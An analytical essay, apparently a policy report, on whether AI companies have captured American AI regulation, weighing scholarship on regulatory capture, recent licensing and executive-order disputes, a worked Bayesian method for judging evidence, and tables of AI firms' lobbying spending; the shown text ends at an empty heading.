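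Of the three experts who discussed competition with Wei and colleagues, two doubted that regulation was a barrier to rivals. One said that companies had no market position to protect because they were not yet making money from their products. That was reasonable in early 2024 but is no longer true. Kahn noted that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026. The other expert said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. This still holds for companies trying to match the leaders, but less so for those that build a cheaper model or adapt an open one. A former congressional staffer suggested a more plausible motive, that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to spend money to catch up.

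Several accusers have commercial interests in the matter. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, Meta was competing with OpenAI and Google when LeCun wrote, and Sacks had technology investments. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations for that reason. These interests are a reason to check the accusers' claims about particular bills. Several of those claims don't hold up well when checked, but the arithmetic of fixed costs is sound.

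### Where a barrier could still arise

The exemptions protect newcomers only as long as their thresholds keep pace with the technology. Ball expects an AI capability that is expensive today to become about ten times cheaper within a year, so a threshold set for today's most advanced models will later cover smaller companies that may be unable to comply. Suppose a training run large enough to trigger a law costs $100 million, and the price of computing halves every two years. After four years the same run would cost $25 million, and many more companies could afford it. New York's law also has a revenue test, so cheaper computing alone would not bring a small company under it. A law with only a computing threshold would not protect small companies in this way unless officials kept raising the threshold.

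Open models raise a problem that no revenue threshold solves. Ball points out that their developers often cannot monitor how people use them or stop people from removing the safeguards. A rule that required such controls before release could therefore amount to a ban on open models above the threshold, even for a company that could easily afford to comply. Liability can have a similar effect, because damages depend on the harm done, and a judgment that a large developer could pay might bankrupt a small one.

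Licensing proposals have also returned. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had each proposed outside testing and a body to certify frontier models. Amodei wants a federal agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a release. Hassabis prefers a body that the industry funds and the government oversees, with reviews that start as voluntary and could later be required for market entry. Altman wants an international forum led by the United States. All three would aim the rules at a small class of frontier models, but their companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification requires.

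Amodei's comparison with aviation helps to distinguish safety rules from rules that protect established companies. The Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's example, decided which airlines could enter the market. Congress ended that control from 1978 but kept the FAA's safety certification, and new airlines still entered. But in aircraft manufacturing, where the FAA also certifies new designs, Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets. The cost of developing an aircraft probably explains more of that than certification does, and frontier AI is also expensive to enter. A licence might keep few companies out of such an industry, but those few could be the only serious challengers.

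## The view that this is ordinary consultation and interest-group politics

Both accusations assume that something has gone wrong in how governments make AI policy, but other observers see little out of the ordinary. In their view, officials who have to write rules for a new technology consult the people who build it, companies and campaign groups press for what they want, and politicians choose between them. Some results please the companies, and critics who dislike those results call them capture.

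### The trouble with the word

In *The Benefits of Capture*, the legal scholar Reiss (2012) calls "capture" a "boo-word" and a "discussion ender." Once someone describes an agency as captured, people presume that its decisions are bad and stop examining them. Scholars use an approving word, "collaboration," for much the same closeness between officials and companies. Collaboration is supposed to include other groups, keep the industry from dominating, and turn out well, but nobody can judge the outcome in advance, and dominance is hard to measure. When an agency adopts a company's view, the company may have captured the agency or simply convinced it.

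Reiss uses "capture" for any very close relationship in which an industry deliberately exerts influence, whether or not the public loses. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, the public always loses something, so capture could not have the benefits that Reiss's title refers to. Even under their definition, her argument shows that closeness alone is poor evidence of capture.

*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of the Carpenter and Moss volume, covers a chapter by Susan Webb Yackee on rules that the US Department of Transportation wrote between 2002 and 2005. Yackee inferred capture where an industry took part far more than others did and consistently got its way. Wallach objects that the data would look the same if businesses had won the argument fairly. Another chapter, on mine safety, suggests that lenient enforcement may be "electorally sanctioned pro-business government."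 That could describe the Trump administration, which, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*, entered office promising to get government out of the AI industry's way. Giving voters what a candidate promised is not obviously capture, although technology investors helped pay for the campaign.

A critic who claims that an industry bent a rule has to say what officials would have written without the industry's influence. Engstrom, in *Corralling Capture*, doubts that anyone can do this reliably, since "virtually any policy can be framed in public interest terms." AI companies, for example, can cite research and competition to argue for exempting open models, or safety to argue for strict testing. Engstrom is also skeptical of cultural capture, which he thinks starts to resemble the marketplace of ideas, where some ideas win and others lose.

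These objections make capture harder to prove without making it less likely. If capture and honest persuasion leave the same evidence, that evidence cannot rule out capture either. Companies can also exploit the bad reputation of the term "capture". *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that an industry may claim that a regulation it dislikes is the result of capture in order to stop it, and that people who distrust big companies are especially likely to believe the claim.

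### What officials gain by staying close

Reiss's best example of useful closeness between regulators and industry comes from aviation. Since 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let airlines and their staff report safety problems in return for a waiver of most penalties. Reiss cites an estimate of about 900,000 reports, which gave the agency information it could not have found otherwise, and research linking them to later safety orders. Fatal accidents have fallen sharply since the 1960s, though Reiss does not claim that the reports caused the fall.

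The same agency also shows the danger. In 2007 investigators found that Southwest Airlines had flown many planes in violation of a safety directive and that some had fatigue cracks. FAA staff close to the airline's management had let it fly problem aircraft and warned it of coming inspections.

Reiss thinks closeness can help officials in other ways. Companies that expect punishment may do only the minimum or bury an agency in documents, while companies that helped write a rule are more likely to obey it. They can also warn of side effects, such as costs that only large firms can bear. But the resulting rule is usually weaker, and sometimes so weak that it protects nobody.

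The case for consulting companies is stronger in AI than in most industries because very few people outside the frontier developers have trained a frontier model. Without their help, legislators might require a developer to prove that a model could never help anyone build a weapon. No developer could comply, because testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot try every possible request to rule one out. The Trump administration used similar reasoning in its June 2026 executive order on frontier models, in which it promised to work "hand-in-hand with American industry," according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. OpenAI also asked for government involvement, and one of its executives said the company would push for mandatory evaluations because no single laboratory should make such decisions alone.

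However, Reiss does not recommend closeness everywhere. Closeness is most useful where officials cannot easily get information without the industry, but there they also cannot easily check what the industry tells them. Reiss therefore wants outsiders to watch the regulator closely in these cases. Closeness also works better when the public notices failures, when victims can complain or sue, and when officials can credibly threaten sanctions. The FAA, for example, faces harsh publicity after every crash, while the Minerals Management Service worked almost unseen until its scandals.

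AI meets these conditions only in part. It gets a great deal of public attention, but the victims of a future catastrophe cannot complain before it happens, and neither UK AISI nor CAISI can impose penalties. How much those bodies depend on companies for technical information is a separate factual question.

Reiss also expects critics to name a realistic alternative. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) propose that Congress create a new expert agency instead of relying on laws written for other purposes and industries. Reiss points out that even a well-funded agency learns about an industry second-hand. But second-hand knowledge can be enough to catch a false claim, and an agency with its own experts would have less need to rely on what companies tell it.

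### Divided companies and rival lobbies

Engstrom finds little solid evidence that concentrated interests systematically defeat the public. He writes that they "often lose, sometimes spectacularly," and that consumers, taxpayers and environmentalists have repeatedly won. In AI policy, large technology companies wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it in 2025 after campaigns against it by child-protection groups, labour unions and musicians who feared AI copies of their voices. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* reports that more politicians have since turned against replacing state laws with nothing, so a new moratorium would probably have to come with some federal rules.

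Other groups lobby and sue as well. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047. Copyright holders have sued most of the leading developers, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. These groups give officials arguments and evidence that the companies would not supply. But competition among interest groups does not guarantee a good result. Callander (2025) describes the politics of new technologies as a "brutal battle between interest groups" in which the public interest is at best incidental. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts that many safety advocates are sincere but sees a risk of the Baptist-and-bootlegger coalition that Andreessen described.

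The companies also oppose one another. Anthropic and OpenAI took opposing positions on state rules in California. In January 2026 Amodei compared letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," as Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* recounts. Companies and investors on opposing sides now finance rival super PACs. An official who hears contradictory demands cannot satisfy everyone, and each company has a reason to expose its competitors' exaggerations. Reiss thinks an agency facing a very divided industry can achieve a great deal without a close relationship with it. Wallach notes that the broadcasters once accused of capturing the Federal Radio Commission were also divided, and that some were the strongest supporters of a wider broadcast band.

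Even when an industry is divided, one company can get a rule written for its own benefit. Philip Morris lobbied hard in the 2000s for a law to have the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, and Congress passed it in 2009 despite opposition from some other cigarette makers. Wallach thinks it is easy to explain Philip Morris's lobbying as an attempt to keep out new competitors.

Companies that disagree in public may also agree on matters that no outsider can contest, and their rivalry does not check terms that suit them all. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment with President Trump at a White House lunch. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the document recommended internal controls, left audits to the companies' own boards, and gave no public authority the job of receiving reports or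 imposing sanctions. Although the companies disagree over chips and state laws, the document contains no demand from any of them for outside enforcement. It does not override existing law, and some of the same companies have asked for binding rules elsewhere.

In December 2026, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted Axios reporters who described Anthropic and OpenAI as "begging" for limits, and added that the companies might want to block new competitors. If the two leading companies ask for the same limits, officials will have to look to smaller developers, academics and campaign groups for objections. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, the columnist Carney (2026) also rejects the word "capture," but for the opposite reason to Reiss. He argues that big business doesn't need to capture AI regulations because it created them.

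The right to lobby also does not bring equal access. Anyone may comment when an American federal agency proposes a rule, but Reiss cites many studies showing that industry takes part more than others do. Companies also stay involved after other participants have left, and some subjects have no campaign group. The June 2026 order provides for Treasury and other agencies to design the new testing framework "with AI developers," and Just Security points out that the order mentions no other group.

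### Whether the government now dominates the companies

A stronger version of this view is that government has more power over the AI companies than they have over government. Its best defender is the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who argued for it in Stratechery after the US Department of Defense fell out with Anthropic in early 2026.

Anthropic had refused to let the department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on "any lawful use" and threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It then moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that Anthropic said the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the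 company. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all military contractors, so Hegseth's order, applied literally, could have ruined it. Thompson thought the law allowed only a much narrower ban. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on the day of Hegseth's announcement.

Thompson argues from power more than from law. He says that rules bind only if someone can enforce them, and that a state cannot easily coerce an opponent that has nuclear weapons. Amodei compares AI to such weapons. If that comparison is right, a private company that reserves the final say over its models is building a power base that could rival the US military, and no government will tolerate that. Thompson concludes that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei. He adds that voters can replace a president but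 not a chief executive. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics writer Noah Smith similarly argues that a nation-state must keep its monopoly on force, so conflict with AI companies is inevitable.

Thompson concedes that current models do not rival the military, so much of the argument is a prediction. But later events supported part of it. In June 2026 the government used an export-control order to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (RANE, 2026) reports that in the same month OpenAI, under government pressure, limited GPT-5.6 to organisations that officials had vetted, but said this should not become the "long-term default." The James Madison Institute explains that officials can demand concessions from a laboratory when its revenue depends on government approval.

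The government may not even need legal authority to restrain AI companies. When the White House intervened over Anthropic's Mythos model, it had no specific power to block the release, and Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that the company could in theory have refused. But refusing risked worsening Anthropic's already poor relationship with the administration. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as involuntary licensing in which nobody, including the administration, seems to know what a company must do to qualify. Companies that controlled their overseers would be unlikely to choose such an arrangement.

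Still, the government's power has limits. In late March 2026 a federal court found the measures against Anthropic unlawful and blocked them with a preliminary injunction, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). Technology leaders also influenced the June order. Lawfare recounts that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. Twelve days later Trump signed a version that cut the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30. The companies won a shorter review but did not prevent the informal licensing that some had feared.

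A government can also dominate one company while favouring another. The June order lets developers and officials choose "trusted partners" who receive early access to a model, but it doesn't define the term. Just Security argues that such discretion strengthens both the White House and the companies closest to it, while smaller companies struggle to catch up. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* links the treatment of Anthropic's models to the company's long feud with the administration. Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?* warns that arbitrary power "can cut in many directions," and suggests Elon Musk and Alex Karp, head of the defence contractor Palantir, as possible future losers. Every company therefore has a reason to seek favour with the people who hold that power.

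Some scholars and commentators reject the idea of a contest between two sides. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) describes a single ruling coalition whose members depend on each other and often quarrel. In GZERO Media's *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question*, political analyst Ian Bremmer writes that technology companies increasingly shape, and sometimes steer, the world alongside states. Thompson's argument is about the United States. Smaller countries cannot threaten a frontier developer in the same way, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute.

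American AI policy resembles ordinary consultation less as the government makes more of it through individual decisions. Engstrom thinks formal rulemaking is fairly well protected from capture because agencies must give notice and take comments. He worries far more about case-by-case decisions, such as whether to enforce a rule against one company, because few outsiders see them. Until he compiled the records of whistleblower lawsuits over fraud against the government, even Congress had no overall picture of which cases the Justice Department chose to join. Under the June order, the National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which AI models need review. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed the wider framework in early August but declined to publish it. Unions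 and small developers that have not seen the framework's terms cannot lobby against them.

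## What evidence would separate capture from expertise-sharing

Suppose a government agency drafts a rule that gives AI developers three days to report a serious safety incident. A large developer tells the agency that its engineers need longer to find out what went wrong, and the final rule allows ten days. Someone worried about corrosive capture would say the company weakened the rule, while someone who sees consultation as normal would say the agency learned how engineers investigate failures. This case is invented, but in real disputes about AI rules, a company has often asked for a change and benefited from it, and few outsiders know why officials agreed.

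### Three things to prove

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry acted with the intent of moving it, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

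They call this the gold standard and say anyone who cannot meet all of it should be careful about what they claim to have shown. For the reporting deadline, the developer's request proves only that it acted. An accuser would also have to explain why three days serves the public better than ten, and show that the developer knowingly pushed for a worse rule and that the agency would probably have chosen a shorter deadline otherwise.

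In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese explains why capture is hard to prove. Anyone can observe lobbying, but not the rule that officials would have written without it. An agency's explanation of a rule is a poor guide to what shaped it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. It can even be unclear whether the industry benefited. Coglianese imagines an industry that persuades a regulator to impose billions of dollars in costs instead of tens of billions. The industry is better off than under the stricter rule, but worse off than with no rule. The public may not have lost anything either, if the stricter rule would have cost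 far more than it was worth.

Benefit to an industry is weak evidence of capture because almost every rule benefits somebody. Stigler advised researchers to infer a regulation's real purpose from who gained by it. The economist Roger Noll replied that all regulation redistributes income, so researchers who look for winners are virtually certain to find some. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Kip Viscusi, who noticed in the 1990s that large firms had stopped asking for changes to federal limits on cotton dust once they complied with them. Viscusi presumed that the firms liked the barrier the limits created for newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that the limits could also have survived through inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing any American policy. Carpenter (2014) makes the same point about statistical studies in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*. A match between policy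 and an industry's wishes may only mean that the industry and the public wanted the same thing.

Even misconduct by regulators may not be enough to prove capture. The Minerals Management Service, which used to regulate offshore drilling, had documented cases of bribery and excessive gifts. But as Wallach recounts, Carrigan found a broad public consensus behind the agency's decision to put energy production first. The bribes were improper, but they do not show that the industry caused that policy.

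Intent is often the hardest element to prove, and an industry may influence officials without leaving any evidence of it. Kwak (2014) argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. In experiments, people trusted members of their own group more even when researchers had assigned the groups arbitrarily. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by the team setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive introduced himself to someone he thought was on the team. "No, I'm one of you," answered the person, who turned out to work for a bank regulator. A bank could benefit from that sense of belonging without having planned it, so there would be no incriminating memo. Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that such influence decided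 a policy, but he thinks agencies that ignore it will protect themselves against little more than bribery.

Wallach warns that if this argument treats an official's sincere agreement with an industry as a possible symptom of capture, people who favour lighter rules cannot defend themselves, because their opinion becomes the evidence against them. Carpenter and Moss avoid this problem by requiring intent for cultural capture too, but that requirement excludes some real cases.

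The amount of proof required should depend on the consequences of finding capture. Intent matters a great deal in an accusation against a named company. An agency that wants to protect its own judgement can act on much less, because it can take inexpensive steps that accuse nobody, such as consulting a wider range of experts or appointing staff to argue against the prevailing view. Moss and Carpenter list both among ways to prevent capture.

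### Yardsticks for the public interest

Whether the ten-day deadline harmed the public depends on how one measures the public interest. One way, which Carpenter suggests in an essay on the website ProMarket, is to compare an agency's decisions with the intent of the statutes that elected politicians passed and courts upheld, as courts already do. If a legislature wanted incident reports so that emergency services could respond quickly, a ten-day deadline works against the law. If it wanted engineers to learn from one another's failures, a later and more complete report may serve the law better.

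Many statutes have several aims. Birhane and colleagues quote the stated purpose of the EU's AI Act, which is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. A developer could cite the first aim to support a longer deadline, and a critic could cite the second to oppose it. A statute's aims also fail as a test where companies may have influenced the legislature, because they may have shaped those aims too. An earlier draft of the bill shows what changed, but that draft may have been too demanding.

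Public opinion is a measure that does not depend on the statute. Birhane and colleagues cite a British survey in which 72% of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. If such views hold steady over several years and differently worded questions, a government that keeps weakening its rules should have to explain why. But few people have an opinion about three days versus ten. A critic who treats a general wish for regulation as opposition to every relaxation is applying a standard that no fact about a particular rule could contradict. Carpenter and Moss's first requirement is meant to exclude such standards.

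Economists would compare expected harms and costs. Suppose the longer deadline saves companies and officials $2 million a year in work on hasty, inaccurate reports, but each year there is a 1% chance that a late warning will allow an extra $300 million of damage. The expected harm is $3 million a year, so the change leaves society $1 million a year worse off. With a 0.5% chance, the expected harm is $1.5 million and society gains $500,000 a year. Nobody can estimate the chance of a rare AI accident that precisely, and the developer probably knows more about it than the agency does. The calculation therefore depends on information from the company whose influence is in question.

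Later outcomes do not answer the question either, because, as Kwak points out, a sensible policy can turn out badly. If a late report led to a disaster next year, critics would still have to show that officials could have known the risk was too high when they extended the deadline.

The yardsticks can easily give different results. Suppose the legislature wanted a fast emergency response, most people want stricter rules, and the chance of a disaster is 0.5%. The longer deadline then fails by the law's aims, probably fails by public opinion, and passes on expected cost. Accusers and company defenders who choose a yardstick after seeing who benefited can nearly always find one that supports their side. It is fairer to name the yardstick first and then check whether another gives the same result. Kwak thinks that for many of the financial policies critics blame on capture, people could plausibly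 disagree about whether they served the public interest. The same is probably true of many AI rules. A change that fails by every reasonable yardstick is a much better candidate for capture.

### Signs that distinguish the two explanations

Carpenter and Moss accept that citizens and policymakers will almost always have to judge capture on inconclusive evidence. The most useful evidence is therefore the kind that would be common if a company had captured the decision and rare if it had only shared what it knew, or the reverse.

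**Can outsiders check the information?** A developer that needs ten days to investigate can show independent engineers records of its past investigations, while one that only wants a weaker rule has more reason to rely on unsupported claims. Tran and colleagues examined the use of sources in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies each cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did.

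Tran and colleagues see this result as little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, since businesses did not overwhelm officials with technical literature. It also means that business comments gave officials fewer sources to check. The result does not cover private meetings, and a comment with few citations may still contain valuable company data. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did. A developer may have good reasons to keep security details out of a public document, so a refusal to show them even to an independent examiner who has agreed to keep them confidential is more telling.

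Advice that runs against the adviser's interest is more likely to be expertise-sharing. Suppose a developer asks for ten days to write a full report but also proposes a duty to send a short warning within 24 hours. The warning duty would cost the developer something, which makes its request for ten days more credible. But the cost has to be large compared with what rivals would pay. A big company may welcome an expensive duty that a small competitor cannot afford, as Viscusi suspected in the cotton dust case. Advice that suits the adviser is much weaker evidence of capture, because honest experts also recommend things that make their work easier.

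**Does access end after an unwelcome finding?** This question matters most for bodies that test models with the developer's permission. A company that wants outside expertise has a reason to keep working with testers who find faults, while a company that uses access as leverage may cut them off. Carpenter and Moss include threats among the ways to capture a regulator, since officials who want to serve the public may back down if they fear retaliation. A company can also have an innocent reason to end access, such as a leak of trade secrets, so it helps to know whether it offered the testers a way back and whether it treated more favourable testers the same way. Continued access proves little if the testers have never published anything unwelcome.

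**Do private requests match public claims?** Olney's 1892 letter about the railroads' regulator is famous partly because he was so frank in private, calling the government's supervision "almost entirely nominal." In the deadline case, the developer might tell the public that it needs ten days for accuracy, while an internal email shows that its investigations take two days and that it wants the other eight to prepare for bad publicity. Departments of a company sometimes contradict each other by accident, but such an email would be direct evidence of intent.

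**Do independent experts want the same change?** In 2003 an American bank regulator proposed rules that would override more state laws on national banks, and received over 2,700 comment letters. Kwak reports that, leaving aside form letters, most writers opposed the rules in every category except one from the banking industry. The regulator made some changes but kept the core of its proposal. By contrast, listeners and manufacturers also supported the Federal Radio Commission's decision of 1927. Counting letters shows whether anyone without a stake in the industry's profits shared its view, though not who was right.

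Independent experts are hard to find in AI. Birhane and colleagues describe scholars who draw high salaries from technology companies while publishing under their university affiliations. An agency would learn most from engineers who take neither money nor computing power from the developer and who give their opinion before they hear what the developer wants.

A good result on one of these questions does not rule out capture, because a company can supply excellent information and still shift a rule in its favor. *Regulatory capture and quality* (2017) presents a formal model in which the chance to sway an official gives an interest group a reason to produce more information. A legislature may therefore prefer an official whom the group can win over with better work, if that official starts out more opposed to the group than the legislature is. In the deadline case, the developer's engineers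 might be right that three days is too short, and its lobbyists might have used that fact to get ten days when five would have been enough.

### How much each sign should change the verdict

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, shows how far a piece of evidence should move someone's opinion. In the deadline case, let "capture" mean that the developer knowingly pushed the agency into a deadline that was worse for the public. Let "expertise" mean that the developer gave honest advice and the agency agreed with it. The real possibilities also include mixtures of the two, and Coglianese adds that laziness or incompetence can lead officials to favour an industry, but two explanations are enough to show the method. The rule is

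P(capture | sign) = P(sign | capture) × P(capture) ÷ [P(sign | capture) × P(capture) + P(sign | expertise) × P(expertise)].

Suppose an observer initially gives capture a probability of 0.30, then learns that the developer's lobbyists met officials privately before the deadline changed. The probability of such a meeting might be 0.9 if the developer captured the decision and 0.7 if it shared expertise, since officials have to hear the advice somehow. In 1,000 similar cases, 300 would involve capture, and 270 of those would include a meeting. The other 700 would involve expertise-sharing, and 490 of those would include one. Capture therefore accounts for 270 of the 760 cases with a meeting, so learning of the meeting raises the observer's probability of capture only slightly, from 0.30 to about 0.36.

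Now suppose the observer had learned only of the internal email. Most companies that capture a decision will not leave such an email where outsiders can find it, so assume the probability of finding one is 0.30 under capture and 0.03 under expertise-sharing. In 1,000 cases, outsiders would find such an email in 90 cases of capture and 21 of expertise-sharing. The probability of capture given the email is therefore 90 out of 111, or about 0.81.

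The email is much less likely than the meeting to turn up when capture has occurred, but it is far better evidence. What matters is how many times likelier a sign is under one explanation than under the other, which is 10 for the email and only about 1.3 for the meeting. The starting probability matters too:

| Probability of capture at the start | After learning only of the meeting | After learning only of the email |
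|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

People can reasonably start from different rows. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation suffers from some weak capture and that strong capture is rare, so the starting figure should be higher for a claim that companies made a rule somewhat worse than for a claim that they made it worse than having no rule. If AI is especially prone to capture, as *Law Proofing the Future* argues, the figure should also be higher for AI than for most industries. After the meeting, a sceptic who began at 0.10 and a critic who began at 0.60 still disagree about whether capture is likely, but after the email both think it more likely than not.

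Failing to find the email is only weak evidence against capture. If a search that would have found any such email finds none, the probability of capture falls from 0.30 to about 0.24, because most captured decisions would not have produced one. People who consider proof of intent too high a standard can therefore still reasonably suspect capture without claiming to have proved it.

Most reported evidence about AI companies' influence is consistent with both capture and expertise-sharing. Reporters and campaigners can count lobbyists, donations, former officials on company payrolls, and rules that turned out to suit the industry. A company that wants to weaken a law will produce all of these, but so will a company that has useful knowledge and a large stake in the result. This limitation applies to Public Citizen's count of AI lobbyists and to most of the 249 instances of capture that Birhane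 and colleagues found in the news.

Accusations of capture are also weak evidence. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, gave interest groups involved in 41 US Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents the same definition of capture and asked whether the industry had captured the process. Groups that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say yes. A losing group's accusation may be correct, but the group would probably make it even if there had been no capture.

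A long list of weak signs can look more convincing than it is. Nine signs as weak as the meeting would raise the probability from 0.30 to about 0.80, but only if they were independent. Lobbying, meetings and hiring usually are not independent, since a company with a lot at stake will do all of them. Treating each as separate evidence would therefore raise the probability too much.

Stronger evidence is mostly in company files and officials' correspondence, and someone needs the power to demand it. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse has proposed that inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American federal agencies, investigate capture. Carpenter calls this a good start because inspectors general have the tools to trace an industry's influence, but he worries that they are already too busy. He thinks courts are poorly suited to the task and doubts that universities can be fully independent while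 they rely on money from governments and corporations.

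## Whether lobbying and election money has changed outcomes

Lobbying reports and campaign finance filings are the fullest public record of how AI companies try to influence American policy. On their own they are weak evidence of capture, but the spending can be compared with the results of the November 2026 elections, and political scientists have long tried to measure what such money buys.

### What six companies spent in Washington

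US law requires organisations that lobby the federal government to report their spending each quarter. The table shows the totals, in millions of dollars, for OpenAI, Anthropic, three larger technology companies that also build AI models, and the chip designer Nvidia.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.2 | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 |
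| Alphabet | 12.0 (Google only) | 14.86 | 16.62 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 9.0 | 10.35 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Nvidia | about 0.6 | 0.64 | 4.95 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | about 0.25 | 1.76 | 2.99 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 0.72 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 1.97 |

Most of the 2025 totals come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Most of the totals for the second quarter of 2026 come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The group Tech Oversight republished Issue One's figures for the first quarter. Neowin's *Here is how much US tech firms spent on lobbying* gives the 2024 totals for Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic's figures from 2024 on are sums of its own reports, as listed on the website Legilist.

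The 2023 column is the roughest. Its figures for OpenAI and Nvidia come from subtracting later years from Issue One's running totals, and Nvidia's includes December 2022. Anthropic's comes from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Alphabet lobbies through more than one subsidiary, but Axios (2025) counted only Google, whose spending rose only from $12 million to $12.1 million in 2024. Most of Alphabet's apparent jump that year therefore probably comes from the change of method. Part of Microsoft's apparent jump also comes from that change.

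*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, again more than any other large technology company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, up 61% on a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the watchdog group POGO. That total doesn't fit the table, because POGO puts the rise since the second quarter at 23%, which implies about $6.1 million for that quarter, while the table's entries for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have counted some fees twice by adding the amounts that outside lobbying firms report to company totals that should already include them.

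OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown from almost nothing, but Meta still spends nearly twice as much as the two combined. The sums are also tiny for companies of this size. At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend about $8 million a year, or roughly 0.01% of the $65 billion in annual revenue that Kahn reported in August.

### What the filings leave out

A lobbying report gives the total spent, the topics covered and the bodies contacted. Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. Its topics included export controls, military procurement, children's online safety, health care, energy infrastructure and Census Bureau funding, and it repeated much the same list under the headings of computing, science and defence. Because it gave only one sum for all of them, nobody outside the company can tell how much it spent on any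 of these subjects.

Anthropic does little besides AI, so its lobbying total is largely spending on AI, but the larger companies' totals also cover other subjects. Neowin reports that the three bills Meta lobbied on most in 2024 all concerned the protection of children. Microsoft's topics in early 2026 included tax, digital trade and software patents, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Clients do not divide their spending by subject, so any such estimate depends on how the analyst treats a client that lists AI alongside other topics.

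Companies don't have to report whether they lobbied for or against a bill. Anthropic listed the AI OVERWATCH Act, a House bill that touches on export controls, without indicating whether it wanted the bill to pass. Issue One alleges that Meta worked behind the scenes to add a clause to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry immunity from child-safety lawsuits, but Meta could have reported its lobbying in the same words if it had supported the whole bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Lobbying totals cannot support that claim, and POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

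Federal lobbying disclosures leave out other spending. Companies report lobbying of state governments, such as California's and New York's, to the states, if anywhere, although states have passed the main American laws on frontier models. Grants to think tanks and universities do not count as lobbying, though many of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues worried about this route of influence. A company also does not have to register its chief executive as a lobbyist if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of the executive's time. According to Issue One, the White House has given seats on an AI advisory council to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Andreessen. An hour with the president costs almost nothing and may be worth more to a company than three months of its lobbying budget.

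### Whether lobbying changes policy

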